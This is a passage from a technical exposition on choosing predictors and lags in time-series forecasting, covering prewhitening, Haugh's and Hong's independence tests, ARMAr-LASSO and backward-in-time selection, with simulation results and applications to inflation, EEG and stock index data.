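where $e_t$ is the filtered noise. Because $\alpha$ is white noise and independent of $e$, the covariance between $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_{t-k}$ is $v_k$ times the variance of $\alpha$, and no other lag contributes to it. Dividing by that variance gives step 4.

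In the pasture example, filtering turns the hump of raw cross-correlations into a single spike. If the effect is 1 and the noise and the rainfall innovations both have variance 1, the filtered correlation is 0.65 at two months and zero at every other lag. Multiplying 0.65 by the ratio of the filtered series' standard deviations, 1.54, recovers the effect of 1.

The filtered outcome can still be autocorrelated, but the usual significance limits hold for unrelated series because $\alpha$ is white noise.

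Gu applies the procedure to Box and Jenkins's data on a gas furnace, where $x$ is the rate of gas flowing in and $y$ is the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. Gu filters both series with a third-order autoregressive model of the gas rate. The first clear effect is at lag 3, and the estimated weights are −0.55, −0.65 and −0.88 at lags 3, 4 and 5. After that they shrink by a factor of about 0.61 per step, so four numbers describe the whole response:

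$$y_t = 0.61\,y_{t-1} - 0.55\,x_{t-3} - 0.31\,x_{t-4} - 0.49\,x_{t-5} + \text{noise}$$

These values are only a starting point. Gu uses them to choose a model for the noise, then estimates all the coefficients together from the original data. SAS's software manual *ARIMA Procedure* describes the same approach, in which the program calculates cross-correlations from the filtered series but uses the unfiltered series for estimation and forecasting. Statistical software still offers the method, and a JMP manual (2026) uses it to choose the lags of a transfer function.

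### What feedback does to the filtered correlations

Feedback breaks the condition that the noise is independent of $x$ at every date. In the system where each series equals 0.8 times the other's previous value plus its own noise, $x$ considered alone is an autoregressive process with a coefficient of 0.64 at lag 2. Filtering both series with that model gives

$$\alpha_t = \eta_t + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t-1}, \qquad \beta_t = \varepsilon_t + 0.8\,\eta_{t-1}$$

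$\beta_t$ and $\alpha_{t-1}$ both have variance 1.64, and their covariance is 0.8 because they share the shock $\eta_{t-1}$. Their correlation is therefore $0.8/1.64$, or 0.49. Since their standard deviations are equal, the estimated effect is also 0.49 instead of 0.8.

Filtering the equation $y_t = 0.8x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ shows where the error comes from:

$$\beta_t = 0.8\,\alpha_{t-1} + (\varepsilon_t - 0.64\,\varepsilon_{t-2})$$

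The filter puts the old shock $\varepsilon_{t-2}$ into the error term. Because of the feedback, that shock also enters $\alpha_{t-1}$, with the opposite sign. The error term and $\alpha_{t-1}$ are therefore negatively correlated, which lowers the estimate by 0.31.

The correlation at the opposite lag, between $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_{t+1}$, is also 0.49 because $y$ affects the next value of $x$ too. All other filtered correlations are zero. In this example, prewhitening gives the right lags and removes the indirect correlations at lag 3 and beyond, but it understates the effect by about 40 percent.

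Even the lags are harder to interpret in the system where each series is 0.3 times its own previous value plus 0.6 times the other's previous value. The table compares the filtered estimates with the true weights, which are the effects of a one-unit rise in $x$ on later values of $y$ with no feedback from $y$ to $x$. A negative lag means $y$ comes before $x$.

| Lag of $x$ | True weight | Estimate from prewhitening |
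|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A regression of $y_t$ on the past of both series has neither problem. Its error, $\varepsilon_t$, is unrelated to everything that happened before $t$, so in a large sample the regression gives coefficients of 0.8 in the first system, and 0.3 and 0.6 in the second.

SAS's *Identifying Transfer Function Models*, another part of the manual, states the same condition. It treats significant cross-correlations at negative lags as evidence of feedback. In that case, it recommends filtering each series by its own model and refers users to other procedures, designed for systems with feedback, to estimate the model. The estimation step is essential because $x$ and $y$ have identical single-series models in both examples above, so filtering each by its own model gives exactly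 the same understated values.

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) used filtered correlations in this more limited way when they studied whether advertising affects total consumption. Firms often set advertising budgets from their sales or profits, so influence could run in either direction. Ashley and his coauthors prewhitened the series and used the cross-correlations to help build a joint model of the two.

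### Testing for any relationship at all

Haugh (1976) turned filtering into a formal test of whether two series are related. Each series goes through its own ARMA model, so both sets of residuals are white noise. If the series are unrelated, each correlation $r_k$ between the residuals has a variance of about $1/T$, and

$$S = T\sum_{k=-M}^{M} r_k^2$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $2M+1$ degrees of freedom in large samples. To test only whether $x$ helps to predict $y$, the analyst sums over the lags at which $x$ comes first.

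The test guards against the false positives that persistence causes in ordinary correlations. But when Pierce applied it to a range of economic series in 1977, he found little or no relationship between most of them. Hong (1996), in *Testing for independence between two covariance stationary time series*, attributes this partly to the test's low power, meaning its limited ability to detect relationships that exist.

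Haugh's test can miss a relationship partly because its sum gives every lag equal weight. Hong simulated pairs of AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.5$ whose innovations had a correlation of 0.2 in the same period and none at other lags. With 100 observations and $M = 5$, Haugh's test detected the relationship in 13 percent of samples at the 5 percent level. Testing the same-period correlation alone would detect it about half the time, but the sum adds ten other correlations that contain only noise. With $M = 12$, the detection rate was 6 percent, hardly more than the false positive rate.

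Hong's test gives short lags more weight than long ones. It detected the relationship in 39 percent of samples with $M = 5$. With 200 observations, the rates were 67 percent for Hong's test and 35 percent for Haugh's. Hong also replaces the ARMA models with autoregressions that use more lags as the sample grows, because the wrong ARMA model would invalidate the distribution of the test statistic.

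The filtering itself is a second cause. In *Money and Income Causality Detection*, Hsiao (1977) compared Haugh's approach with a direct regression in a simple one-lag model and showed that Haugh's test statistic is smaller whenever the two series are correlated in the sample. Hsiao writes that the method "overkills" and suggests that this may partly explain Pierce's results.

The 0.8 system shows the loss in a large sample. The innovation in $x$ at time $t-1$ is $\eta_{t-1} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t-2}$, but only $\eta_{t-1}$ adds information about $y_t$ beyond the past of $y$. The other term comes from $y$ and acts as noise. The innovation in $x$ therefore explains 24 percent of the variance in $y$ that the past of $y$ leaves unexplained, whereas a regression on $x_{t-1}$ and the past of $y$ explains 39 percent.

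One of Hsiao's alternatives avoids this loss. To test whether $x$ helps predict $y$, it filters $y$ by its own past but replaces the innovation in $x$ with the residual from regressing $x$ on current and past $y$. In the 0.8 system this residual is $\eta_t$. Its correlation with the next value of the filtered $y$ is 0.62, whose square is the 39 percent from the regression.

Measurement error is a third cause, which Schwert pointed out in 1979, according to Belongia and Dickey's *Prefiltering and Causality Tests*. Filtering removes most of the variation in a persistent series but little of the noise in its measurements. If an AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.9$ and innovations of variance 1 is measured with independent noise of variance 1, the noise makes up 16 percent of the variance of the measured series. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous measurement from each measurement raises that share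 to 64 percent.

Too little filtering is also a risk. Belongia and Dickey examined a fixed filter that the economist Christopher Sims had proposed in 1972 for most economic series:

$$z_t = \ln x_t - 1.5\,\ln x_{t-1} + 0.5625\,\ln x_{t-2}$$

They applied the filter to 204 months of American data on the price level, manufacturing wages and the money stock. A test for white noise with a critical value of 7.4 gave 64 for prices, 60 for wages and 31 for money, so all three filtered series were still strongly autocorrelated. When they fitted a third-order autoregressive model to the price series itself, the residuals passed the test with a value of 5.9.

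In *Comparing alternative tests of causality in temporal systems*, Geweke, Meese and Dent (1983) used theory and simulations to compare eight tests of whether one series helps to predict another. They preferred regression tests that include past values of the outcome. A forecaster who already plans to fit such a regression gains little by testing the filtered series first, though a plot of the filtered correlations still helps in choosing which lags to try.

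### Several correlated predictors

With more than one predictor, the Box-Jenkins procedure can fail even without feedback. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are white noise with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7 in the same period, and only $x_1$ affects the outcome, with a weight of 1 at lag 1. The procedure then gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.7 at that lag, although its true weight is zero. Prewhitening cannot fix this, because it removes only a series' correlation with its own past, and white noise has none. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ remains.

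Predictors that differ in persistence also need different filters. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are AR(1) processes with $\phi = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.3$ respectively, the filter that whitens $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ with a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.34. Florida State University's *The Linear Transfer Function (LTF) Identification Method* explains that usually no single filter whitens all the predictors.

The linear transfer function method, which these teaching notes describe, gives up filtering and estimates the lag weights of all the predictors at once:

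1. Regress the outcome on the current value and $K$ lags of every predictor. Choose a $K$ that is large enough to cover the likely effects, and give the errors a simple provisional model, such as AR(1), with a seasonal term if necessary.
2. Subtract the fitted effects from the outcome to estimate the noise series.
3. If the noise is not stationary, difference all the series and repeat.
4. Use the pattern of the estimated weights to choose a compact form for each predictor's effect, as in the gas-furnace equation, and use the autocorrelations of the estimated noise to choose its model. Then re-estimate everything.

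In the example, $x_2$ now gets a weight near zero because the regression contains both predictors. The provisional error model is probably wrong, but it makes the significance tests in the first step more trustworthy than assuming white-noise errors would.

The method can also work under feedback if the shocks to the series are independent and the final error model is correct. In the 0.3 and 0.6 system, the noise around the effect of $x$ is AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.3, so the usual provisional model happens to be correct. A wrong error model would leave past shocks in the error term, and feedback would make those shocks correlate with the predictors.

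The drawback is the number of coefficients. With the current value and ten lags of each predictor, two predictors need 22 coefficients and twenty need 220. Lags of a persistent predictor are also collinear, so the estimates can be too imprecise to show a clear pattern.

### Why LASSO selects irrelevant predictors

With many predictors, forecasters often let the LASSO choose among them. It selects the coefficients $a_i$ that minimize

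$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t - \sum_i a_i x_{i,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term measures the fit and the second penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients. If the predictors have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the sample, LASSO moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than $\lambda$.

Correlated predictors make this selection unreliable. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and both have a true coefficient of 1, while $x_3$ has no effect but has correlation $\rho$ with each of them. The LASSO shrinks the first two coefficients to $1-\lambda$, which leaves a remainder of $\lambda(x_1 + x_2)$. The covariance between $x_3$ and this remainder is $2\rho\lambda$. A predictor enters the model when its covariance with the remainder exceeds $\lambda$, so $x_3$ enters if $\rho$ is above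 0.5, however large the sample.

With several relevant predictors, the sum of the irrelevant predictor's correlations with them is what matters. If there are ten, all with positive coefficients, an average correlation just over 0.1 in absolute value is enough to push the sum past the threshold of 1 in absolute value. Chance correlations in the sample have the same effect as true ones. For unrelated white-noise series with 100 observations, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and exceeds 1 in absolute value about 0.2 percent of the time. At $\phi = 0.9$, the standard deviation is 0.98 and the sum passes the threshold about 31 percent of the time. This rough calculation ignores correlations among the relevant predictors and the effect of the errors.

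Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli tested the effect of persistence in *ARMAr-LASSO* by simulating 20 independent AR(1) predictors. Ten of them affected the outcome one step later, each with a coefficient of 1. The samples had 50, 100 or 250 observations, and the autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ ranged from 0 to 0.95. The variance of the predictable part was always ten times that of the errors.

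As $\phi$ rose, the largest sample correlation between predictors grew and the smallest eigenvalue fell. The LASSO's estimation error increased and it selected more irrelevant predictors, but it found about as many relevant ones. With strong persistence, the problem was still present at 250 observations.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the predictors' persistence, because the errors had the same $\phi$. Chance correlations between persistent predictors and persistent errors can also bring an irrelevant predictor into the model.

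### LASSO on the innovations

Tonini and colleagues propose to apply the LASSO to filtered predictors. The idea developed from their earlier paper, *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods*. The current method, ARMAr-LASSO, has two steps:

1. Fit a separate ARMA model to each predictor and keep the residuals, $\hat u_{i,t}$.
2. Run the LASSO with these residuals and several lags of the outcome as the candidate predictors.

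The residuals are close to white noise, so chance correlations among them are no larger than among independent observations. Because the residuals cannot explain the outcome's persistence, the second step includes lags of the outcome.

In one case this model is exact. Suppose $y_t$ is the sum of $\alpha_i x_{i,t}$ over all predictors plus an error, and the predictors and the error are all AR(1) processes with the same $\phi$. Then

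$$y_t = \sum_i \alpha_i u_{i,t} + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

where $u_{i,t}$ and $\omega_t$ are the innovations of the predictors and the error. This is the common-factor restriction again, and it now has to hold for every predictor.

Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that the model is, in general, misspecified. If the persistence differs between series, the coefficients on the innovations are still the true $\alpha_i$, but the error term contains past values that a better model could use. For example, let the outcome be the sum of one predictor with $\phi = 0.9$ and an error with $\phi = 0.5$, each with innovations of variance 1. When the predictor's current value is known, the best forecast has an error variance of 1, compared with 1.17 for ARMAr-LASSO with one lag of the outcome and no penalty, and 1.33 for a regression on the current predictor alone.

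The loss can be much greater if the outcome's past contains little information, as with stock returns. When the predictor is a dividend yield with $\rho = 0.98$, its latest innovation makes up only 4 percent of its variance. A model that used the innovation instead of the yield would discard about 96 percent of any predictive signal in the yield, and lagged returns could restore very little of it.

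The theory also assumes there is no feedback. The predictors' innovations must be independent of the error's innovations at every lag, so a shock to the outcome cannot affect the predictors later. Different predictors may have correlated innovations in the same period but not in different periods, which rules out most cases where one predictor drives another over time. All the series must be stationary ARMA processes, and the estimated residuals must become accurate for all predictors together as the sample grows. Under these and some technical conditions, Tonini and colleagues prove upper bounds on the errors of the coefficients and the fitted values. These bounds shrink as the sample grows if the number of relevant predictors does not increase too quickly.

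In the 0.8 system, which violates the first assumption, ARMAr-LASSO with no penalty and two lags of the outcome gives $x_{t-1}$ a coefficient of 0.57 in a large sample. This is closer to 0.8 than the 0.49 from prewhitening, because the lags of $y$ account for part of the old shock. The one-step error variance is 1.19, which is lower than the 1.64 from using only past values of $y$ but higher than the 1 from a regression on the original series.

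### Simulations of ARMAr-LASSO

In the main simulations, ten predictors had a coefficient of 1 and the rest had no effect. The table shows results for 150 observations and 150 predictors when the predictors and errors were AR(1) processes with the same $\phi$, so the filtered model was exact. The innovations of neighbouring predictors had a true correlation of 0.8. The last two columns give the errors of ARMAr-LASSO relative to the ordinary LASSO.

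| $\phi$ | Relevant predictors found, LASSO | Relevant predictors found, ARMAr-LASSO | Irrelevant predictors selected, LASSO | Irrelevant predictors selected, ARMAr-LASSO | Relative coefficient error | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.1% | 97.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 93.6% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 87.3% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
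| 0.95 | 85.3% | 96.3% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

At $\phi = 0.9$, the ordinary LASSO selected about 19 of the 140 irrelevant predictors and ARMAr-LASSO selected about 2. At $\phi = 0.3$, the two methods performed almost equally. The comparison favors ARMAr-LASSO's forecasts because the ordinary LASSO had no lags of the outcome and so could not use the autocorrelation of the errors.

A second set of simulations added fairer competitors and gave the predictors different ARMA models, so the filtered model was no longer exact. One competitor was the LASSO with lags of the outcome. Another, GLS-LASSO, filters all the series with a model of the errors. A dynamic-regression LASSO adds two lags of every predictor and of the outcome, and FarmSelect applies the LASSO to what remains of the predictors after removing common factors. The next table gives the results for 150 observations and 150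 predictors, without a common factor, when the variance of the signal was ten times that of the errors.

| Method | Relative coefficient error | Relative forecast error | Relevant predictors found | Irrelevant predictors selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 1 | 1 | 87.0% | 14.6% |
| LASSO with lags of the outcome | 0.95 | 0.97 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| GLS-LASSO | 0.90 | 0.88 | 91.4% | 10.7% |
| Dynamic-regression LASSO | 0.89 | 0.99 | 86.5% | 5.7% |
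| FarmSelect | 1.07 | 0.94 | 81.8% | 16.5% |
| ARMAr-LASSO | 0.60 | 0.75 | 96.6% | 2.4% |

Adding lags of the outcome to the ordinary LASSO reduced the forecast error by only 3 percent, so in this setting most of the gain came from filtering the predictors. GLS-LASSO also filters the predictors, but with the wrong model if their persistence differs from that of the errors. An AR(1) predictor with $\phi = 0.9$, filtered with a coefficient of 0.5, still has an autocorrelation of 0.63. The dynamic-regression LASSO is the most general of these models, but it estimates 452 coefficients from only 150 observations.

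When the predictors shared a common factor, ARMAr-LASSO selected 95 percent of the relevant predictors, compared with 79 percent for the dynamic-regression LASSO, but it also selected more of the irrelevant ones, 8.3 percent compared with 5.4 percent. Tonini and colleagues' claim that their method selected predictors better than its competitors in all these settings is therefore slightly too strong. ARMAr-LASSO still had the lowest forecast errors, even though the common factor breaks the assumption about innovations, so the method tolerates some departures from its theory. None of these simulations included feedback.

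In another simulation, the choice of lags for the outcome mattered more than the choice of filter. All the predictors and the errors were second-order autoregressive processes, so the model needed two lags of the outcome. With only one lag, the forecast error at the higher signal strength was almost twice that of the same regression with the true innovations, and increasing the sample to 300 observations did not reduce it. Filtering the predictors with an AR(1) model, which is also too short, raised the forecast error by only 4 to 12 percent, and extra lags did little harm.

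### Forecasting Euro Area inflation

Tonini and colleagues also used the method to forecast consumer price inflation in the Euro Area, with 309 monthly series from January 1997 to December 2018. The target was average inflation over the next 12 or 24 months minus the latest month's rate. They re-estimated every model each month on a 120-month window. The LASSO methods selected from at most 308 other series, and some also included lags of those series among the candidates. The benchmark was an autoregressive model of the target alone.

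| Method | Forecast error relative to the benchmark, 12 months | Forecast error relative to the benchmark, 24 months | Variables selected, 12 months | Variables selected, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO with lags of the target | 1.39 | 1.08 | 65.8 | 62.2 |
| GLS-LASSO | 1.38 | 1.44 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Dynamic-regression LASSO | 1.56 | 1.07 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| FarmSelect | 1.33 | 1.21 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
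| ARMAr-LASSO | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6.2 | 11.8 |

The four competing LASSO methods all forecast worse than the benchmark, which ignored the other series. At 12 months, ARMAr-LASSO had a 32 percent smaller error than the ordinary LASSO, but most of that gain came from avoiding the errors that the extra predictors had added to the ordinary LASSO's forecasts. Its 5 percent advantage over the benchmark was not statistically significant. The 11 percent advantage at 24 months was significant at the 5 percent level, though the evaluation covers only about five separate 24-month periods.

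ARMAr-LASSO selected almost all its predictors from the consumer price components, whereas the ordinary LASSO relied mostly on industry surveys, interest rates and unemployment. In a few months between late 2008 and early 2010, ARMAr-LASSO selected many more variables from several groups. The true predictors of inflation are unknown, so it is unclear which method chose correctly. GLS-LASSO selected the fewest variables but had the largest error at 24 months, so using fewer predictors does not guarantee a better forecast. The exercise used revised data, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

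## Choosing variables and lags when the series interact

In a large sample, regressing on the past of all the series gives the right coefficients even when there is feedback between them, whereas prewhitening does not. A short sample has too few observations to estimate a coefficient reliably for every lag of every series, so the forecaster has to choose which lags and series to include.

### One joint model or one equation per series

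A VAR with $k$ lags of $n$ series has $nk+1$ coefficients in every equation, and the forecaster chooses only $k$. Separate dynamic regressions require choosing $n^2$ lag lengths, one for each predictor in each equation. Least squares can estimate the equations one by one in both cases, so the two approaches differ only in which lags each equation contains. A VAR can include lags that have no effect, and its $k$ can suit the system as a whole but not the one series the forecaster wants to predict.

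To compare models, Vlachos and Kugiumtzis use the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which Schwarz proposed in 1978. For one equation it is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = T\ln\hat\sigma^2 + K\ln T$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared residual, $K$ the number of coefficients and $T$ the number of observations. Lower is better. Even a useless lag lowers $\hat\sigma^2$ a little in the fitted data, so the second term adds a penalty of $\ln T$ for each coefficient. With 100 observations, one more lag has to reduce the residual variance by 4.5 percent to be worth including, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.1. For a whole VAR, the logarithm of the determinant of the residual covariance matrix replaces $\ln\hat\sigma^2$, and $K$ counts the coefficients in all the equations.

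The surest way to find the lowest BIC is to fit every candidate model. If each of 16 series can have zero to three lags, one equation has $4^{16}$ candidates, or about 4.3 billion. At a thousand regressions a second, fitting them would take about 50 days. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis give the count as $3^{16}$, about 43 million, which leaves out one of the four options. Their later count for 25 series, $4^{25}$, includes all four.

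### Two shortcuts that fail

A common shortcut, which Vlachos and Kugiumtzis call component-wise selection, is to regress the outcome on the lags of each series separately, let the BIC set the number of lags in each regression, and put all the chosen lags into one equation. Their dynamic regression from the first section, now with an equation for the second series as well, shows what goes wrong:

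$$y_{1,t+1} = 0.7\,y_{1,t} - 0.2\,y_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,y_{2,t} + e_{1,t+1}, \qquad y_{2,t+1} = 0.6\,y_{2,t} + e_{2,t+1}$$

The correct orders for the first equation are (2,1), meaning two lags of $y_1$ and one of $y_2$. Regressing $y_1$ on its own past gives the correct two lags. Regressing it on the past of $y_2$ gives BIC values of −6602, −7086, −7139 and −7128 for one to four lags. The lowest value is at three lags, so this shortcut gives three lags of $y_2$ instead of one.

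The two extra lags reflect indirect correlations. The value $y_{2,t-1}$ affects $y_{1,t}$, which affects $y_{1,t+1}$. When the equation omits past values of $y_1$, the successive lags of $y_2$ have weights of 0.50, 0.35, 0.145 and 0.03. Once the equation contains both lags of $y_1$, only the first weight remains.

Persistence makes it even less reliable to choose predictors with separate regressions, because a regression on another series alone leaves the outcome's own persistence in the errors. Chance correlations between persistent series then pass the BIC's threshold about as often as they pass the usual significance test. Separate regressions can also miss a predictor that matters only in combination with another, such as outdoor temperature when heating offsets its effect.

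A different shortcut picks the best single predictor, regresses the outcome on it, and then looks for the predictor that best explains the residuals. This tends to stop too early. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1.95, which includes most of the effect of $x_2$. The residual is $x_2 - 0.95x_1$ plus the noise, and $x_2$ explains less than 1 percent of its variance. Regressing $y$ on both predictors would reduce the residual variance by 9 percent. With 100 observations, a 9 percent reduction is enough to lower the BIC but a 1 percent reduction is not, so the search ends with one predictor. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis tried this method in a pilot simulation and report that it performed very badly on short, collinear series.

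### Backward-in-time selection

Their own procedure refits the whole equation each time it adds a lag, so every candidate has to improve on the lags already there. It starts from the most recent values, on the assumption that these usually matter more than distant ones. For one outcome series, the steps are:

1. Start with no lags of any series and compute the BIC.
2. For each series in turn, add its next lag to the current equation, refit by least squares and compute the BIC.
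3. If the lowest of these values is below the current BIC, keep that lag and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, extend each series by two lags instead of one, then by three, and so on up to a fixed maximum. This allows for a series that acts only after a delay. If an extension lowers the BIC, keep the best one and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when no extension helps.

The table traces the search for the first equation of the example.

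| Current orders | Current BIC | Candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −4783 | (1,0): −7525; (0,1): −6602 | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | −7525 | (2,0): −7732; (1,1): −8751 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | −8751 | (2,1): −8964; (1,2): −8741 | (2,1) |
| (2,1) | −8964 | (3,1): −8954; (2,2): −8956 | none |

The search then tries longer extensions and settles on the true orders, (2,1). An exhaustive search selects the same orders. For a VAR, the BIC is lowest at (2,2), which includes one useless coefficient. For 16 series and up to three lags, backward-in-time selection needs at most a few thousand regressions.

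The method has two weaknesses. It never removes a lag once it has added it, and it includes every lag of a series up to the chosen order. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis (2015), in *Granger Causality in Multi-variate Time Series*, changed it to keep only the lags that lower the BIC. In their illustration, the outcome depends on its own value one step earlier and on a second, driving series four steps earlier. The original version selected five lags and the modified version three, of which two were correct. The third was the driving series at lag 3. It probably entered as a substitute for lag 4, which the search reaches later, because the driving series has an AR(1) coefficient of 0.4.

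### Simulated forecasts

Vlachos and Kugiumtzis compared five ways of choosing lags: exhaustive search, a VAR, backward-in-time selection, the one-at-a-time shortcut, and including all lags up to the maximum. They combined each with least squares, ridge regression, principal components and partial least squares. In each of 1,000 simulations per setting, they chose and estimated the models on the first three quarters of 100, 200 or 400 observations and made one-step forecasts of the rest. They report the normalized error, the mean squared error divided by the variance of the series, so a forecast as accurate as the mean scores 1.

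The first system was a four-variable VAR with two lags and several zero coefficients, so the true lag orders differed between equations. The table gives the normalized errors for least squares with 100 observations and a maximum of five lags.

| Method | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Series 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.814 | 0.333 | 0.141 | 0.213 |
| VAR | 0.796 | 0.326 | 0.135 | 0.219 |
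| Backward-in-time | 0.841 | 0.359 | 0.139 | 0.211 |
| One at a time | 0.920 | 0.723 | 0.198 | 0.235 |
| All lags | 0.996 | 0.404 | 0.166 | 0.271 |

The VAR was best for three of the four series. It found the correct maximum lag of two in 97 percent of the samples, probably because all four equations provide evidence about the same lag. Ridge regression further lowered the VAR's error for series 1, to 0.771. Exhaustive search minimizes the BIC, but in short samples the model with the lowest BIC does not always forecast best.

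With 400 observations, exhaustive search, the VAR and backward-in-time selection had forecast errors within 0.007 of each other for every series. But backward-in-time selection identified the exact lag orders for series 1 in only 34 percent of the samples, compared with 90 percent for exhaustive search, so forecasts can be nearly as good with the wrong lags. The one-at-a-time shortcut still had an error of 0.420 for series 2, compared with about 0.274 for the other methods. Correlated shocks raised the errors slightly but did not change this pattern.

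The second experiment used 81 two-variable systems with random coefficients, one for each combination of one to three lags of each variable in each equation. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis gave each method a score across all 162 equations that measures how far its error variance is from the true model's, so zero is ideal.

| Method | 100 observations | 200 observations | 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
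| Exhaustive search | 1.340 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| VAR | 1.240 | 0.241 | 0.050 |
| Backward-in-time | 1.890 | 0.248 | 0.045 |
| One at a time | 5.961 | 1.868 | 0.505 |
| All lags | 2.432 | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| All lags, ridge regression | 1.772 | 0.382 | 0.088 |

The VAR was again best in the shortest samples. Backward-in-time selection did worse than ridge regression on all the lags, which involves no selection. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis's claim that their method was consistently among the best therefore does not hold for this setting with 100 observations.

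The third experiment favoured their method more. It used the collinear series with a shared component described earlier. The target was the average of three of the other series, which made the eight series perfectly collinear. The maximum lag was three. The table gives normalized errors for 100 observations, and a strong shared component is one with coefficient $c = 2$.

| Method | No shared component | Strong AR(1) component | Strong two-lag component |
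|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.694 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| VAR | 0.741 | 0.580 | 0.870 |
| Backward-in-time | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.625 |
| One at a time | 0.825 | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| All lags | 1.001 | 0.777 | 0.826 |
| All lags, ridge regression | 0.825 | 0.585 | 0.633 |

The VAR failed when the shared component depended on its last two values, because its selected lag order was almost always one. A second lag of all eight series adds eight coefficients to each equation. With 75 observations for fitting, this lowers the BIC of a single equation only if it reduces the residual variance by about 37 percent. A dynamic regression can add a second lag of one series, which lowers the BIC if it reduces the residual variance by more than 5.6 percent. More data helped the VAR little. Its error with 400 observations was still 0.780, compared with 0.538 for backward-in-time selection.

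Ridge regression mattered most when the model had too many lags. With the strong two-lag component, it lowered the one-at-a-time shortcut's forecast error from 0.708 to 0.625, level with backward-in-time selection. It barely changed the forecasts from backward-in-time selection in any experiment. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis point out that regularization cannot restore a lag that the selection step left out.

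### Brain recordings and stock indices

The first application to real data used electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity on the scalp, from one patient with epilepsy. The recordings had 25 channels, sampled every hundredth of a second. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis fitted each model by least squares to a four-second window and forecast the next window one step at a time. There were $4^{25}$ possible models, about $10^{15}$, which was too many to search exhaustively. The table shows how much larger each method's median error was than that of backward-in-time selection, averaged over the channels.

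| Method | Four to three hours before the seizure | Last hour before the seizure | During and after the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 15.2% | 12.4% | 51.3% |
| One at a time | 10.0% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| All lags | 14.3% | 11.3% | 37.9% |

Partial least squares narrowed these gaps to between 5.5 and 33 percent. Ridge regression made all three competitors worse in the earliest recording and better in the other two. The researchers had also hoped that forecast errors would help distinguish the phases of a seizure, but the more accurate forecasts did this only slightly better.

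The second application forecasted the daily returns of stock indices in 23 developed markets from 2004 to 2009. Each model used one year of data, about 260 days, to forecast the next year from up to three lags of all the indices. The table gives the average normalized errors.

| Method | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-in-time | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| One at a time | 0.922 | 0.909 |
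| VAR | 1.002 | not reported |
| All lags | 1.186 | 0.929 |

The VAR never included any lags, so it forecast the mean return. One lag of every index adds 23 coefficients to each equation, and with 260 observations the BIC would require a 39 percent reduction in the residual variance to justify them. The available reduction was closer to 10 percent. Backward-in-time selection had a small advantage over the one-at-a-time shortcut, and ridge regression halved that advantage.

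Forecasts were best for Australia (0.679) and Japan (0.770), and no better than the mean for the United States (1.011) and Canada (1.022). Time zones probably explain much of this difference. Markets in Asia and the Pacific close before New York opens, so they respond to American news on the next calendar day. If so, a few lags of a few indices would contain most of the useful information, which suits a method that can select those lags and leave out the others.

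None of these experiments includes a model that uses only the target's own past, so they do not show how much the other series contributed. They also omit the LASSO, and Vlachos and Kugiumtzis acknowledge that the comparison with it and other more sophisticated methods remains to be done.

Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis compared modified backward-in-time selection with the LASSO on how well each finds the true links between series. In a five-variable system with 100 observations and a maximum of five lags, backward-in-time selection found 82 percent of the true links, the LASSO 67 percent and a full VAR 56 percent. Backward-in-time selection also wrongly identified 6.5 percent of the absent links as present, compared with 2.3 percent for the LASSO and 1.6 percent for the VAR. When they raised the maximum to ten lags, the VAR found only 16 percent of the true links, while the other two methods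 changed little. The results for the first four-variable series show that better detection of links does not always lead to better forecasts.

### Least-angle regression

Least-angle regression, which Efron and colleagues introduced in 2004, modifies the search on residuals so that it does not stop so early. It subtracts the first predictor's effect only until another predictor explains the remainder equally well. It then adjusts the fit for both together until a third explains the remainder as well as they do. In the example where $y = x_1 + x_2$, both predictors have the same correlation with the outcome, so the second enters immediately.

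In *Least angle regression for time series forecasting with many predictors*, Gelper and Croux adapt least angle regression to time series. They first fit an autoregressive model to the outcome, then rank the predictors by how well they explain the model's residuals, treating all the lags of a predictor as one block. They use the BIC to choose the number of predictors and one lag length for all of them, then estimate the final equation by least squares. The method allows more candidate predictors than observations. It lies between a VAR and a dynamic regression because it can drop a series but cannot give each series its own lag length.

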